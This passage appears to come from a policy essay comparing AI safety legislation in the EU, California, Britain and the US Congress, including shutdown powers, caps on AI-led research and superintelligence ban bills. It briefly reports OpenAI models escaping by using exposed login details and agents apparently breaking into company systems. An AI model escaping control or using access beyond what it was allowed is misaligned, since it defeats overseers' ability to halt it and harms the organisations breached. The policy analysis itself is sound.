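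The postponement left the frontier-model duties in place. It happened mainly because the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were not ready. The EU had passed the law years ahead but could not finish the preparatory work in time, which is an argument for funding that work when the law passes. The frontier duties relied on a shorter code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. Experts in the 2024 Policy Delphi had rated enforcement resources as more important than clever drafting for a durable AI Act, and the delay gives their view some support.

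### California's second attempt

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would restore much of what he had vetoed. The press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to each company. Independent evaluators would check models throughout training and use. Officials could limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. Companies would have 48 hours to report most incidents, down from 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin adds that they would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one.

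The conditions on the shutdown power resemble those in Pfizer. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. A company could still object that judges would rarely second-guess an official who claims to be preventing a catastrophe.

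The limit on AI-led research is harder to get right. The report recommends standby authority to impose a cap, but says, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign group AI Special Session wants a cap now, because officials may recognise the danger too late. Triggers that depend on somebody's judgement often have this weakness. Companies would disclose every quarter how they divide their computing power, which would help, but Wiblin warns that companies could relabel AI research as something else.

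A cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on AI-led research also leaves the total free to grow. A company that spends 40 of its 100 units on this research could meet a 20 percent cap by doubling its computing to 200 units, without cutting the research. A limit on the total amount would prevent this, but officials would have to forecast how much is dangerous.

The evaluators would need protection from the companies they examine. A METR staff member told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories, CalMatters reports. The recommendations suggest that officials could assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them. Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, concedes there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

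None of this is law. On 1 December Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills and that he would issue an executive order the following week to let agencies start preparing (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, the day the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, takes office. The legislative specialist Chris Micheli told KALW that action before then is unlikely (*Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but Wiblin notes that he did not mention the cap.

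A law that California passes through the ordinary process in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Wiblin thinks AI could begin doing essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027. If he is right, the law would come about six months too late. An urgency bill takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If Wiblin is wrong about the timing, a hurried bill might leave poor definitions in law for years, although its reporting duties would do little damage.

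### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain has no law of this kind. On the day of Newsom's announcement, a House of Commons committee published a report on what was missing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The government's AI Security Institute tests models only because companies let it. The committee points out that the institute is not a regulator and has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or hearing about an incident. It identifies ten gaps:

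- definitions of acceptable harm and risk
- a legal right of access to models
- independent verification of safety claims
- controls on training, containment and a company's internal use
- evidence of safety before release
- compulsory incident reports
- power to restrict or halt a model
- safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- liability and redress
- protection for whistleblowers

The American states address some of this with incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, and the EU has a power to halt. But none of the four laws has a separate test for publishing a model's weights, although nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. By the reasoning about irreversible harm, a rule made in advance would be most useful here. Dickinson's worry about lost inventions would also be strongest here, because thousands of small developers build on published models.

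The committee does not expect any single approach to close the gaps, so it suggests combining targeted rules, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. This is reasonable, but it leaves ministers free to choose the least demanding measure first.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham began with international action, calling on 30 November for an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Its principles would be human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent but did not announce a legal duty. The AI Security Institute told him it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to International Business Times UK's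 *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the shortest forecasts are right, an agreement a year away may come too late, but a national law would do little to control models that companies develop in the United States or China.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

Some legislators want to ban the most dangerous systems outright. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities. Officials could show that a system meets this definition only by forecasting the damage or after it has happened. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", and most of its practical effect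 would depend on what ministers put in that category.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American version the same month. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process is running, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Many models already on sale exceed that threshold. The pause is an unusual form of prohibitory precaution because developers could not end it by proving their models safe and would have to wait for the government to set up the review process. If Congress failed to fund the new department, the temporary pause could last indefinitely.

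The argument for a ban is that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti!* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned a Westminster audience of a serious chance of a "Chernobyl-sized" AI disaster and called a permanent loss of human control the worse possibility. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Nobody can check such a figure, but a legislator who believed the chance was even a tenth as high would find most ordinary drawbacks of a ban acceptable.

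One of the best objections to the ban, raised by its own supporters, is that a national law cannot stop another country from developing superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, accepts this, and both bills would oblige their governments to seek a treaty. The essay in *Breakthrough Journal* instead disputes the ban's premise, arguing that there is little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition and that most AI risks are likely to resemble older ones that call for less sweeping remedies. Its two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI. Their point about volition also matters less than they suggest, because an AI that breaks into a company's systems does the same damage whether or not it wanted to.

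Neither bill is close to becoming law. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers backed Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Its second reading was due on 13 November. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described an upcoming debate as the first of its kind, which suggests that MPs had not debated the bill as scheduled. The American bills are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control, but President Trump could still veto them.

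### Resilience as the alternative

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments unsure about AI's future should prioritise resilience. They returned to resilience with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026. The three expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

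The events of 2026 give this view some support. OpenAI found that its escaped models had used login details that other organisations had left exposed on the internet. Ordinary security work would have closed that route to both the models and human hackers, and a legislature could have recommended such work without predicting an AI escape. The need for it is also growing. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

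Resilience helps only those who survive the first failure, as Marchant and Stevens conceded for engineered flu viruses. It also takes time. If people and organisations determine the pace of change, hospitals and power companies can replace weak systems before attackers exploit them. But attackers' tools will improve faster than a hospital can buy new software if AI begins to improve itself within a year or so, as Wiblin fears.

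The approach does not remove the need for legislation either. Somebody has to pay for backup systems, and a company that cuts spending on security puts others at risk as well as itself. Governments also need near-miss reports to learn which weaknesses AI agents are exploiting, and SB 53 does not clearly require these reports.
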